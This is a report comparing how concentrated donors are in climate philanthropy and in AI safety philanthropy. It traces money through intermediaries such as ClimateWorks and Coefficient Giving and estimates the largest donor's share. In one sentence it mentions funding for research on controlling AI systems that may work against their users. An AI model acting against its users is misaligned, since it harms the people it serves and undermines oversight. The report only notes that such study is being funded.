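# Donor concentration in climate philanthropy and AI safety philanthropy

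## The two causes, their donors and the question of concentration

Climate philanthropy is private giving to limit climate change by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The term excludes giving to help people adapt to a warmer world, which is counted separately. AI safety philanthropy is private giving to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy work and training people for the field. Many large foundations and wealthy individuals fund climate work, whereas one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and a few others have given much less. Donor concentration is the degree to which a cause's money comes from a few givers.

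### What the money pays for

Much climate philanthropy pays for research, advice and campaigning that may change what governments and companies do. For example, the International Council on Clean Transportation supplies regulators with research on policies that cut vehicle emissions, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *International Council on Clean Transportation*. In December 2024, the ClimateWorks Foundation in San Francisco committed $1.5 million over two years to Iniciativa Climática de México for work on road transport. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Grants database* lists $244.5 million in grants for that year, including $91.1 million for transport.

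In an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described three uses of the AI money: helping people find out what the most capable systems can do, supporting technical and policy safeguards against the worst cases, and bringing new people into the field. Coefficient Giving, the organisation that advises her, has supported Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking skills that evaluators run before a model's release, and MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. This is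 far larger than Coefficient's typical grant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders from a grantmaking platform, puts Coefficient's smallest grants at $12,000.

Governments and companies also fund both kinds of work. Four multilateral climate funds, which pool government money, approved 176 projects worth $2.37 billion between January and October 2025, according to Climate Policy Radar's *Uncovering climate finance data using the Climate Project Explorer* (2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million alignment research programme whose backers include Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic. This report compares private giving to the two causes, and includes public or company money only where leaving it out would make the comparison misleading.

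### From donor to grantee

A gift can pass through several intermediaries before it is spent. The original donor is the person, couple or endowment that provides the money. A grant adviser chooses or recommends grants made with other people's money. A regrantor receives grants and uses the money to make its own. The final grantee spends the money on research, campaigns or teaching.

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and Tuna, his wife, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff and relies on outside recommendations. In 2023, across all its causes, the foundation funded $575 million of grants recommended by its main adviser, Coefficient Giving, and about $4 million of other grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent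 in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, which separate legal entities then award. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Good Ventures among those entities, along with Coefficient's own public charity and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders advise on where the money goes). Coefficient and Good Ventures are separate but closely tied. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the four board seats at the company that employs Coefficient's grant staff, and Tuna chairs that board. Good Ventures' *Governance* shows that they also hold two of the three seats on the foundation's board.

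Many outsiders have treated Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as the same thing, which Coefficient's *The Story Behind Our New Name* calls "not quite true anymore". Berger's (2026) *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly a fifth of the money was therefore not the couple's, but that figure covers all of Coefficient's causes, and the fraction within AI safety may be quite different. Equating the two can also make the couple's giving look too small, because Moskovitz funds some AI safety work outside Coefficient. In 2026 he became the second funder, after Tallinn, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, as Manifund reports.

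In the climate example, the middle link is a regrantor, ClimateWorks. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave it $10 million in April 2024 for twelve months of general operating support, according to Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* (2024). Hewlett had helped start ClimateWorks in 2008 with the Packard and McKnight foundations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *ClimateWorks Foundation*. General support lets ClimateWorks choose which grants to make. Its staff vet the proposals, and a vice president, the chief executive or the board approves each grant, depending on its size. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) shows that it received $334.8 million in contributions that year and made $229.8 million in grants. Nobody can trace Hewlett's $10 million, about 3 per cent of those contributions, to the Mexican road transport grant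 or to any other.

The practical difference between an adviser and a regrantor is who can say no. Good Ventures can turn down a grant that Coefficient likes, and sometimes does. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit the foundation. Hewlett has no such say over each grant that ClimateWorks makes out of general support. (A donor can keep part of the choice by earmarking, and Hewlett has also given ClimateWorks money specifically for removing carbon dioxide from the air.)

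Money can pass through more than one regrantor. In 2024 ClimateWorks passed $12.8 million to the Energy Foundation, which also regrants, so the same dollar could appear in the grant lists of three organisations, and anyone who added the lists together would count it three times. AI safety has regrantors as well. Coefficient made a $25.6 million grant in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and by November 2026 BlueDot had itself made 1,276 small grants. Counting donors therefore requires tracing the money back to the people or endowments it came from.

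### Three meanings of concentration

Someone who calls a cause concentrated may mean that it has few original donors, or that few people choose the grants, however many donors there are. Or they may be thinking of a single grantee that depends on one donor.

ClimateWorks illustrates why donors should be distinguished from the people who decide how the money is spent. It works alongside 80 funders, according to ClimateWorks Foundation's *About us*. Packard Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* shows that Packard, one of those funders, gave it $10 million for general support in 2025, the same amount Hewlett gave the year before. Yet a single staff and board decide where such general support goes. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI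 and Biosecurity* (2026). It is not obvious whether this makes choice more or less concentrated, because fewer people review each grant but individual grantmakers now make more of the decisions that used to go to senior staff.

Resolution announced that Coefficient would be its only funder at the start, and that it hoped to raise money from a mixture of sources later. Another research group, FAR.AI, has Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A long list of funders can still be misleading. Devex's *International Council on Clean Transportation* names both Hewlett and ClimateWorks among the council's largest funders, but some of ClimateWorks' money comes from Hewlett, so they may amount to somewhat less than two independent sources.

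A cause can have any one of these features without the others. Suppose, for example, that private donors give $12 million a year to clean up lakes, and consider three ways that giving could be arranged.

- **Twelve panels.** One donor gives the whole $12 million but hands $1 million to each of twelve panels, which judge independently. Each panel backs a different university laboratory. Every laboratory has a budget of $10 million and gets the other $9 million from government.
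- **One fund.** Twelve donors put $1 million each into a common fund. Its director alone picks the grants, and sends $1 million to each of the same twelve laboratories.
- **Twelve patrons.** Twelve donors choose for themselves. Each pays the entire $1 million budget of a different small campaign group.

| Arrangement | Original donors | Independent choosers | Largest donor's share of each grantee's budget |
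|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve panels | 1 | 12 | 10% |
| One fund | 12 | 1 | under 1% |
| Twelve patrons | 12 | 12 | 100% |

If the donor behind the twelve panels stops giving, private funding for lakes falls to zero, but no laboratory loses more than a tenth of its budget. If one donor leaves the common fund, each laboratory loses little money. However, a mistaken belief held by the fund's director can distort every grant. If one of the twelve patrons stops giving, one group probably closes and the other eleven carry on as before.

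In real causes, these features do tend to occur together at the extreme. Where grantees have no income apart from the cause's private gifts, the largest donor's share of the cause's funding equals the average of its shares of the grantees' budgets, weighted by budget size. A donor who supplies 75 per cent of such a cause's funding must therefore supply at least 75 per cent of some grantee's budget. The laboratories with the twelve panels are an exception only because government provides most of their income.

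### What depends on it

Resilience is how well a cause keeps going when a donor leaves or cuts back. It depends on the number and relative size of the original donors, how heavily each grantee relies on one of them, and whether the donors are likely to cut back at the same time. Twenty foundations whose money all depends on the same stock market offer less protection than twenty with unrelated sources of money.

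Strategic diversity is how widely a cause's money is spread across different approaches by people who judge independently. It depends more on who decides where the money goes than on who gives it. A rich donor who lets a dozen people with different views choose may produce more of it than a dozen donors who all follow one adviser.

The remaining judgement is about neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. Donors expect diminishing returns, so they use neglectedness as a sign of how much good further money could do. If funders take the best opportunities first, the next dollar in a crowded field does less good than the early dollars did, while in a nearly empty field the best opportunities may still be available. Neglectedness is useful for comparing causes because they seldom share a measure of success. There is no agreed way to weigh a tonne of carbon dioxide against a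 slightly lower chance of an AI disaster, but researchers can, with some effort, add up what donors spend on each. Coefficient Giving (2025) uses neglectedness as one of three criteria for choosing causes, along with importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply) and tractability (how much philanthropic money can contribute to progress). Its example is lead poisoning, which causes around a million deaths a year, similar to malaria or tuberculosis. Before Coefficient and its partners started a dedicated fund, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on lead, less than 1 per cent of what either disease received.

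AI safety looks very neglected next to climate on this test. In an article asking new donors to enter the AI field, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic money for climate mitigation in 2023 was about 20 times the amount for AI safety in 2024. The test is valid only if other things are equal, and often they are not. Tuna herself told Stanford PACS that neglectedness alone does not make a cause worth funding, because a problem can lack money for the good reason that progress is hard.

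Concentration also means that a single funder's plans can change the total quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and in September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times as much. A donor relying on the 20-to-1 ratio in late 2026 would be using a figure from before that increase.

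## Counting the climate donors

Private donors worldwide gave an estimated $11.7–18.4 billion to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of all philanthropic giving, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). Foundations supplied about $6 billion of it, ClimateWorks' chief executive, Helen Mountford, said in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation. The other $5.7–12.4 billion came from individuals, most of whom have not been publicly identified. A list of named climate donors can therefore cover half of the money at best, and perhaps only a third.

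### How ClimateWorks reaches its totals

ClimateWorks estimates foundations' climate giving by adding up their grants. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition of the same study, uses data from more than 90 leading climate foundations, supplemented by websites, tax filings and partners' databases. It counts money in the year a foundation pays it, if the payment schedule is known. If the length of a grant is unknown, it counts the whole sum in the first year. By this method, foundation giving rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $2.3 billion in 2020, $3.4 billion in 2021, $4.2 billion in 2022 and $4.8 billion in 2023.

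ClimateWorks revises its figures every year, so numbers from different editions may be inconsistent. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put growth in 2024 at 30 per cent, although the 2024 total of $6 billion is only 25 per cent more than the 2023 total of $4.8 billion. Rounding or a revised figure for 2023 would explain the difference.

The figure for individuals is much less certain. Two research firms, Barton Consulting and Wealth-X, estimated the whole market for 2023 at a midpoint of roughly $10.5 billion, excluding very large gifts, which they put at between $215 million and $1.9 billion. After further checks, ClimateWorks settled on $5–11 billion, including the large gifts. The firms' midpoint is near the top of that range, so ClimateWorks seems to have thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

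ClimateWorks has close ties to the donors it counts. *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) lists the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation among its funders. Packard's president is about to chair its board. These ties probably help it get figures that foundations do not publish, but Esmaeili and colleagues break the total down only by sector, strategy and region, not by foundation. No complete public table of climate giving by foundation has been found. One table of 19 foundations covers 2011 to 2015, before some of today's largest donors had started giving.

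### The large donors

No single source lists what each climate donor gives. The broadest starting point is Inside Philanthropy's *Green Heavyweights* (2022), which ranks the 25 largest environmental grantmakers in the United States by their 2021 giving. Most of its figures come from the funders themselves, and it excludes foreign foundations.

More recent figures exist for a few donors. Elgin and Alexander (2026), in *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind*, report on Amazon's founder and his former wife, MacKenzie Scott. They write for Bloomberg News, whose owner, Michael Bloomberg, is another of the donors. Grantable's *Sequoia Climate Foundation* draws on the 2024 tax return of that foundation, which is based in California and little known outside the field.

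| Donor | Latest yearly giving found | Year | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie Scott | over $1 billion | 2025 | Gifts to environmental groups | Elgin and Alexander |
| Bezos Earth Fund | at least $400 million ($183 million in 2025) | 2026 | Climate and nature | Elgin and Alexander |
| Sequoia Climate Foundation | $305.4 million | 2024 | All its giving | Grantable |
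| Gates Foundation | $398 million | 2021 | Agricultural development | Inside Philanthropy |
| Breakthrough Energy (Bill Gates) | not found | | | |
| Hewlett Foundation | $293 million | 2021 | Climate, energy and conservation | Inside Philanthropy |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | $275 million | 2021 | Environment, including oceans | Inside Philanthropy |
| Packard Foundation | $177 million | 2021 | Environment, including marine research | Inside Philanthropy |
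| MacArthur Foundation | $51.4 million | 2021 | Environment, mainly climate | Inside Philanthropy |
| IKEA Foundation | not found | | | |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation (Christopher Hohn) | not found | | | |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | not found | | | |
| Rainier Climate (Steve Ballmer) | not found | | | |
| Sergey Brin Family Foundation | not found | | | |

The amounts should not be added together, because they come from different years and cover different things. The 2021 figures may also be badly out of date. The Earth Fund, which made the largest pledge, led the ranking that year with $586 million, but by 2025 it was giving less than a third as much. Sequoia's giving rose from $126 million in 2021 to $305.4 million in 2024, which was more than the Earth Fund gave in 2025.

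Some of the donors without a figure are large. Esmaeili and colleagues report that the IKEA Foundation put $100 million into a single electric transport programme in 2024. Elgin and Alexander found that Brin's foundation and Rainier had increased their climate giving in recent years, but both declined to comment. As a rough check on the old figure for Bloomberg, Giannotti (2026), in *Experts highlight climate philanthropy as ‘strategic’*, cites a Financial Times analysis that found over $3 billion of climate commitments in a decade, or about $300 million a year.

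Several donors outside the table gave comparable amounts in 2021, including the Rockefeller Foundation ($196 million) and Laurene Powell Jobs's Waverley Street Foundation ($125 million). Excluding regrantors, 13 donors in Inside Philanthropy's ranking gave more than $100 million each. The 25 mid-sized funders in a companion list, *Green Middleweights* (2022), gave $556 million in total, slightly less than Bezos alone.

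### Pledges counted as payments

In February 2020 Bezos promised $10 billion, which the Bezos Earth Fund says it will pay out by 2030. The fund had granted about $2.4 billion by late September 2026, according to Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030*. That is about $360 million a year since the pledge. Counting the pledge as $1 billion a year for ten years would therefore make Bezos look nearly three times as large a donor as he has been.

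The fund's giving has varied considerably around its average. It announced $791 million of grants in 2020, its first year. *What's inside the $10B Bezos Earth Fund* (Si, 2024) reports that it had paid out $1.7 billion by May 2024. If the two cumulative figures are comparable, the fund added about $700 million over the next 28 months, or $300 million a year. It would have to grant about $1.8 billion a year from now on to keep the promise by the end of 2030. Elgin and Alexander describe current spending as roughly half the pace needed, but $400 million a year is less than a quarter of $1.8 billion.

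Estimates of how much of the pledge has been used also depend on whether they count money allocated, granted or spent. In June 2026 Elgin and Alexander wrote that the fund had allocated 28 per cent of the pledge, which would be $2.8 billion. Three months later it had granted only $2.4 billion. "Allocated" presumably includes money that the fund has set aside but not yet awarded. By December, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) put the amount spent at about a quarter of the pledge.

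ClimateWorks avoids most of this problem by counting a gift only once payments begin and then spreading it over the life of the gift. A $50 million gift over ten years counts as $5 million a year. The Rockefeller Foundation's 2023 promise of $1 billion over five years would count as $200 million a year, close to what the foundation gave in 2021. Bloomberg's $3 billion is also a total of commitments, so the average of $300 million a year may differ from what he has paid.

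Plans can also understate actual grants. Sequoia planned to make $267 million of grants in 2024, according to an Inside Philanthropy headline, but its tax return shows $38 million more.

### Investments counted as grants

Inside Philanthropy reported that Gates had raised more than $1.5 billion for Breakthrough Energy by late 2022. Counting that sum as his climate giving would be wrong, because others may have contributed some of it. Breakthrough also combines philanthropy and advocacy with investing, and investors expect their money back, perhaps with a profit. Two non-profits in the network were making grants at the time, but Inside Philanthropy could not determine how much they gave. Breakthrough has since cut back, so even an accurate figure from then would be a poor guide to 2026.

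To distinguish grants from investments, it is better to check whether the recipient owes anything back, such as repayment, interest or shares, than to rely on the funder's wording. Bloomberg Philanthropies calls its environmental spending "investments", and Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) uses the same word about a fund that makes grants.

Separating philanthropy from commercial investment matters more for climate than for most causes because the commercial sums are so large. Investment in clean energy reached $2.2 trillion worldwide in 2025, according to Menon and Dooley. If a third of 1 per cent of that were miscounted as philanthropy, it would exceed everything foundations gave for climate in 2024.

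### Nature and farming counted as climate

The Gates Foundation came second in the 2021 ranking with $398 million, all of it for agricultural development. Some of that work may cut emissions, but the foundation did not name climate change as a main concern, and nobody has published how much of the money went to such work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) came twentieth with $54.1 million, mostly because of its farm animal welfare grants.

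The Bezos Earth Fund has a similar problem, although its pledge was always for nature as well as climate. Its *Our Programs* lists a $2 billion commitment to conserving and restoring nature, a fifth of the pledge. *The Bezos Earth Fund has given away $2.4 billion* (Lake, 2026) reports that the fund put $100 million into saving endangered species in October 2026. That could mean breeding animals in captivity or controlling invasive species, which may be well worth doing but is not climate mitigation. The fund's press releases for the same year include $100 million for green spaces in eight American cities and $34 million for new clothing materials.

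A climate count should also include some grants for land. ClimateWorks counts work to prevent deforestation, which releases carbon, and to lower emissions from farming. Forests and farming received about $2.3 billion of the $16.4 billion that Esmaeili and colleagues tracked over five years. Under ClimateWorks' definition, most of the more than $100 million in grants that the Earth Fund made for the Amazon rainforest in November 2026 would count. The definition excludes money for adaptation, which reached $870 million in a single year, according to Holder's *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*.

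The 25 American funders in Inside Philanthropy's ranking gave about $3.9 billion in 2021, or $3.7 billion without the two large regrantors among them. ClimateWorks counted only $3.4 billion of climate giving that year by all the world's foundations. Part of the difference may come from counting awards instead of payments, and ClimateWorks may treat Scott as an individual. But a lot of the 23 remaining funders' environmental money probably also went to something other than cutting emissions.

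### Money counted twice

The regrantors in that ranking are ClimateWorks, with $132 million, and the Energy Foundation, with $99 million. Inside Philanthropy acknowledges that the ClimateWorks figure double counts money from other funders in the ranking. Together, the two regrantors make up 6 per cent of the ranking's total.

Newer donors make the counting harder. Bezos, Scott and Powell Jobs are among a growing number of billionaires in the field, many of whom have relied heavily on regrantors while setting up their own operations, according to Inside Philanthropy. Powell Jobs's foundation, for example, has given to Climate Imperative, as has Lukas Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune. Climate Imperative paid out $540 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, according to OpenGrants' *Grantmakers in Environment*. That database ranks organisations by the grants they pay, whoever supplied the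 money, so the ranking leaves out most of the original donors. The New Venture Fund, which also manages other donors' money, comes first with $2 billion.

Joint initiatives can also cause double counting, even when no funder gives money to another. The $100 million for endangered species is the Earth Fund's part of a $500 million alliance of nine organisations. Each member makes its own grants, so adding the alliance's $500 million to the members' totals would count all of it twice. Forests, People, Climate, a group of funders that Packard helped to create, has raised more than $1.2 billion, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much of it already appears in the members' accounts.

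The simplest way to avoid counting money twice is to leave regrantors off the list of donors. But this also leaves out money that regrantors collect from donors too small or too private to be listed. That money should stay in the total, counted under other donors, though the amount is usually a guess because American public charities don't have to publish their donors' names. Tax returns are also easy to misread. For example, ClimateWorks reported gross receipts of $371.2 million for 2024, which is the money it took in, not the grants it made.

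These errors distort concentration in different directions. Counting a pledge as money already paid exaggerates the largest donor's share. Counting regrantors as donors inflates the total and adds names to the list, so giving looks less concentrated than it is.

### The largest donor's share

The top share is the fraction of a cause's funding that comes from its largest donor. For climate, it can only be given as a range, because nobody publishes a full list of donors. The lower end is based on Sequoia's $305.4 million in 2024. If all of that went towards cutting emissions, the largest climate donor that year gave at least as much. The upper end is based on counting Scott's 2025 gifts as $1 billion, all of it for climate.

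| Donor and year | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $305 million | All private giving, high estimate ($18.4 billion) | 1.7% |
| Scott, 2025 | $1 billion | All private giving, low estimate ($11.7 billion) | 8.5% |
| Sequoia, 2024 | $305 million | Foundation giving ($6 billion) | 5.1% |
| Scott, 2025 | $1 billion | Foundation giving ($6 billion) | 16.7% |
| Bezos Earth Fund, 2021 | $586 million | Foundation giving in 2021 ($3.4 billion) | 17.2% |

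A defensible range is therefore about 2 to 9 per cent of all private climate giving, or 5 to 17 per cent of foundation giving. The foundation range is better for comparison with AI safety, where the known money also comes from foundations and a few very rich people. The range for all private giving depends on the rough estimate for individuals.

The upper figures are probably too high. Panorama Global reports that Scott gave $7.17 billion to all causes in 2025. Many of her gifts are unrestricted, so an environmental group could spend the money on wildlife or clean water. Inside Philanthropy warned that its estimate of her environmental giving for 2021 might be inflated for much the same reason. If ClimateWorks counts her as an individual, her $1 billion also has to be added to the $6 billion, which lowers the share to 14 per cent.

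The calculation for Scott also divides a 2025 gift by a 2024 total. Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. Randall Kempner, who runs a coalition of climate funders, told Elgin and Alexander that giving may be declining. If foundation giving had dropped by a tenth in 2025, Scott's share would be 18.5 per cent instead of 16.7.

A donor larger than Scott could be missing. One of the foundations without a figure would have to give over $1 billion a year to overtake Scott, or about a sixth of all the foundation money that ClimateWorks found. It seems unlikely, though not impossible, that nobody would have noticed a total that large. An anonymous individual is harder to rule out. But even if one person had made every very large individual gift of 2023, and those gifts came to the full $1.9 billion, that person would have supplied between 12 and 20 per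 cent of private climate giving that year, far less than half.

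## Counting the AI safety donors and tracing the money to its source

Thirteen organisations gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, according to figures Manifund had collected by 1 November 2026. Organisations are easier to count here than in climate philanthropy because most of the known money passes through a few of them. The original donors are harder to identify because some of the organisations share donors and others do not name theirs.

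### Giving by organisation

| Organisation | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Statements by its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
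| Astralis Foundation | not found | $100 million | Target in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published grant recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
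| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $11 million | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not found | about $10 million | A pledge, spread over several years |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Donations to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money left in the fund it replaced |

Coefficient gave more in 2025 than all the others combined ($409 million compared with $157 million), and it expects to do so again in 2026 ($1 billion compared with about $850 million).

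Most of the other organisations handle other people's money. Longview designs giving strategies for wealthy people. Astralis, which works from Britain and Sweden, pools gifts from several donors, as does the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Lightcone Commons is an online platform where donors pick evaluators whose advice they trust and split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants to fund. BlueDot and Manifund pass on money that others gave them.

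The original donor is clear in three cases. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, provides the money for the GTR fund. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is not seeking donations, so it presumably has its own capital, but Manifund does not identify who provided it.

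### Tracing the money to its donors

Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists more than 800 AI safety funders. The number of independent sources of money is smaller, because the largest donors give through several organisations.

Nobody has published how much of Coefficient's AI safety money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. If all of the roughly $200 million that other donors supplied in 2025 had gone to AI safety and been counted in the $409 million, the couple would still have provided about half of Coefficient's AI total. Their share is probably much higher, because Coefficient works on about a dozen causes and said in 2025 that in AI it typically advises other donors on gifts they make independently. Many of those gifts may not appear in its grant list.

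For 2026, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post that Coefficient staff published in May, predicted around $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Dozens of donors whom Coefficient advises would add to that, and some of them have billions to give.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Tallinn as the only funder of that year's $34.33 million. When the fund invited applications for 2026, it again named only Tallinn and estimated that all its rounds together would distribute $20–40 million. Moskovitz then joined, and the main round alone recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is funding $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's amount is almost the same as the year before, so nearly all of the fund's growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the largest donor in the field.

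Both men also give through Lightcone Commons. In July 2026 its founder, Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, published a tentative list of funders for the first round:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
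| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60 per cent of the $24 million on this list. Two of the other donors are funds with their own donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August. Lightcone has since raised its forecast for the round to about $45 million and removed most of the individual amounts, so outsiders cannot tell who supplied the extra money, roughly $20 million.

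The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons together add only one large donor besides Coefficient, Tallinn, and some smaller or anonymous ones. There was a similar overlap in an earlier round, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its grant process at the same time as another programme, Lightspeed Grants. The two had different evaluators, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

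Tallinn also backed the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him as a backer alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation, which is also one of the large climate donors.

The same overlap can make a grantee look less dependent on one donor than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the research group's 2025 supporters as diverse and names five of them:

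- Coefficient Giving.
- Schmidt Sciences.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money that year was all Tallinn's.
- The AI Safety Fund, which Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn helped to pay for.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which has itself received grants from Coefficient.

The amounts are also very unequal. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI in September 2025. If FAR.AI's total was close to $30 million, Coefficient supplied more than 90% of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 depended on FAR.AI finding matching gifts elsewhere.

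Counting organisations can also hide donors. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, in several countries, and none dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, so its donors are not the people who have grown rich at those companies. They may still overlap with others in the table. Beckers, who funds the GTR programme, is quoted on Astralis's homepage, though that does not prove he gives to Astralis. Astralis also works with Macroscopic on some grants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a joint call for proposals, worth about $10 million, on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

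Together, these figures give a rough list of original donors for 2026. The list counts all of Coefficient's $1 billion as coming from Good Ventures, as the May post suggests, and uses the July amounts for Lightcone Commons.

| Original donor | Route | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | $1,034 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own grants | $250 million |
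| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | $44 million |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences | $20 million |
| Jan Beckers | GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million |
| Unnamed or not traced | Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the rest | about $490 million |

Moskovitz's gifts outside Coefficient add only about 3 per cent to the couple's total. Tracing therefore changes the size of the largest donor little, but it matters a good deal for anyone looking for independent money among the smaller funders. The last row is the bigger problem, because about a quarter of the expected money has no published original donor. Longview alone accounts for $200 million of that money. It could come from five people or fifty, and some of it could come from donors higher up in the table.

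### How reliable the figures are

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is the most important figure, but its statements are inconsistent about what that covers. One of its job adverts gives around $1 billion as the 2026 total for AI and biosecurity together, and Manifund also describes the sum as being for catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient's September forecast was for AI work alone, and it listed biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. The forecast is more detailed than the advert, so the $1 billion is more likely to be for AI alone. If the advert is right, the AI figure would be below $850 million.

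Coefficient's plans have also changed quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May its staff were predicting $1 billion, and in August alone they committed $352 million.

Outsiders cannot check these sums against Coefficient's public database. It lists $287 million of grants for 2026 so far from the two funds that Manifund counts, which is less than Coefficient committed in August. The database omits at least three grants that Coefficient has announced elsewhere: up to $160 million for Resolution, $10 million for a new institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million. The rest of the $1 billion is unpublished or not yet committed.

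The 2025 figure is more reliable, but still not exact. Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's main AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million. Totals for past years can also change. The catastrophic risks fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

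A more serious problem for comparisons with climate is that Coefficient reports what it commits, whereas ClimateWorks tries to count money in the year a foundation pays it. Redwood's $70 million covers two years. Coefficient also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Together these two grants add $138 million to Coefficient's commitments, but spread evenly over their terms they come to about $58 million a year. Under ClimateWorks' rule, Coefficient's giving would probably look much smaller in 2026 and larger in 2027 and 2028.

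Investments also complicate the count. Coefficient and Good Ventures have begun to invest in companies working on AI safety and biosecurity, and they expect to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027. By default, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial stake in companies their policy grants might affect. The company gets money for safety work and the malaria charity gets an asset of uncertain value, so a careless count could include the same money under both causes.

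The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. The programme includes biological defences and the effects of AI on young people, some of which would fall outside AI safety. Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September, so AI safety groups cannot have received $250 million by then and may have received very little.

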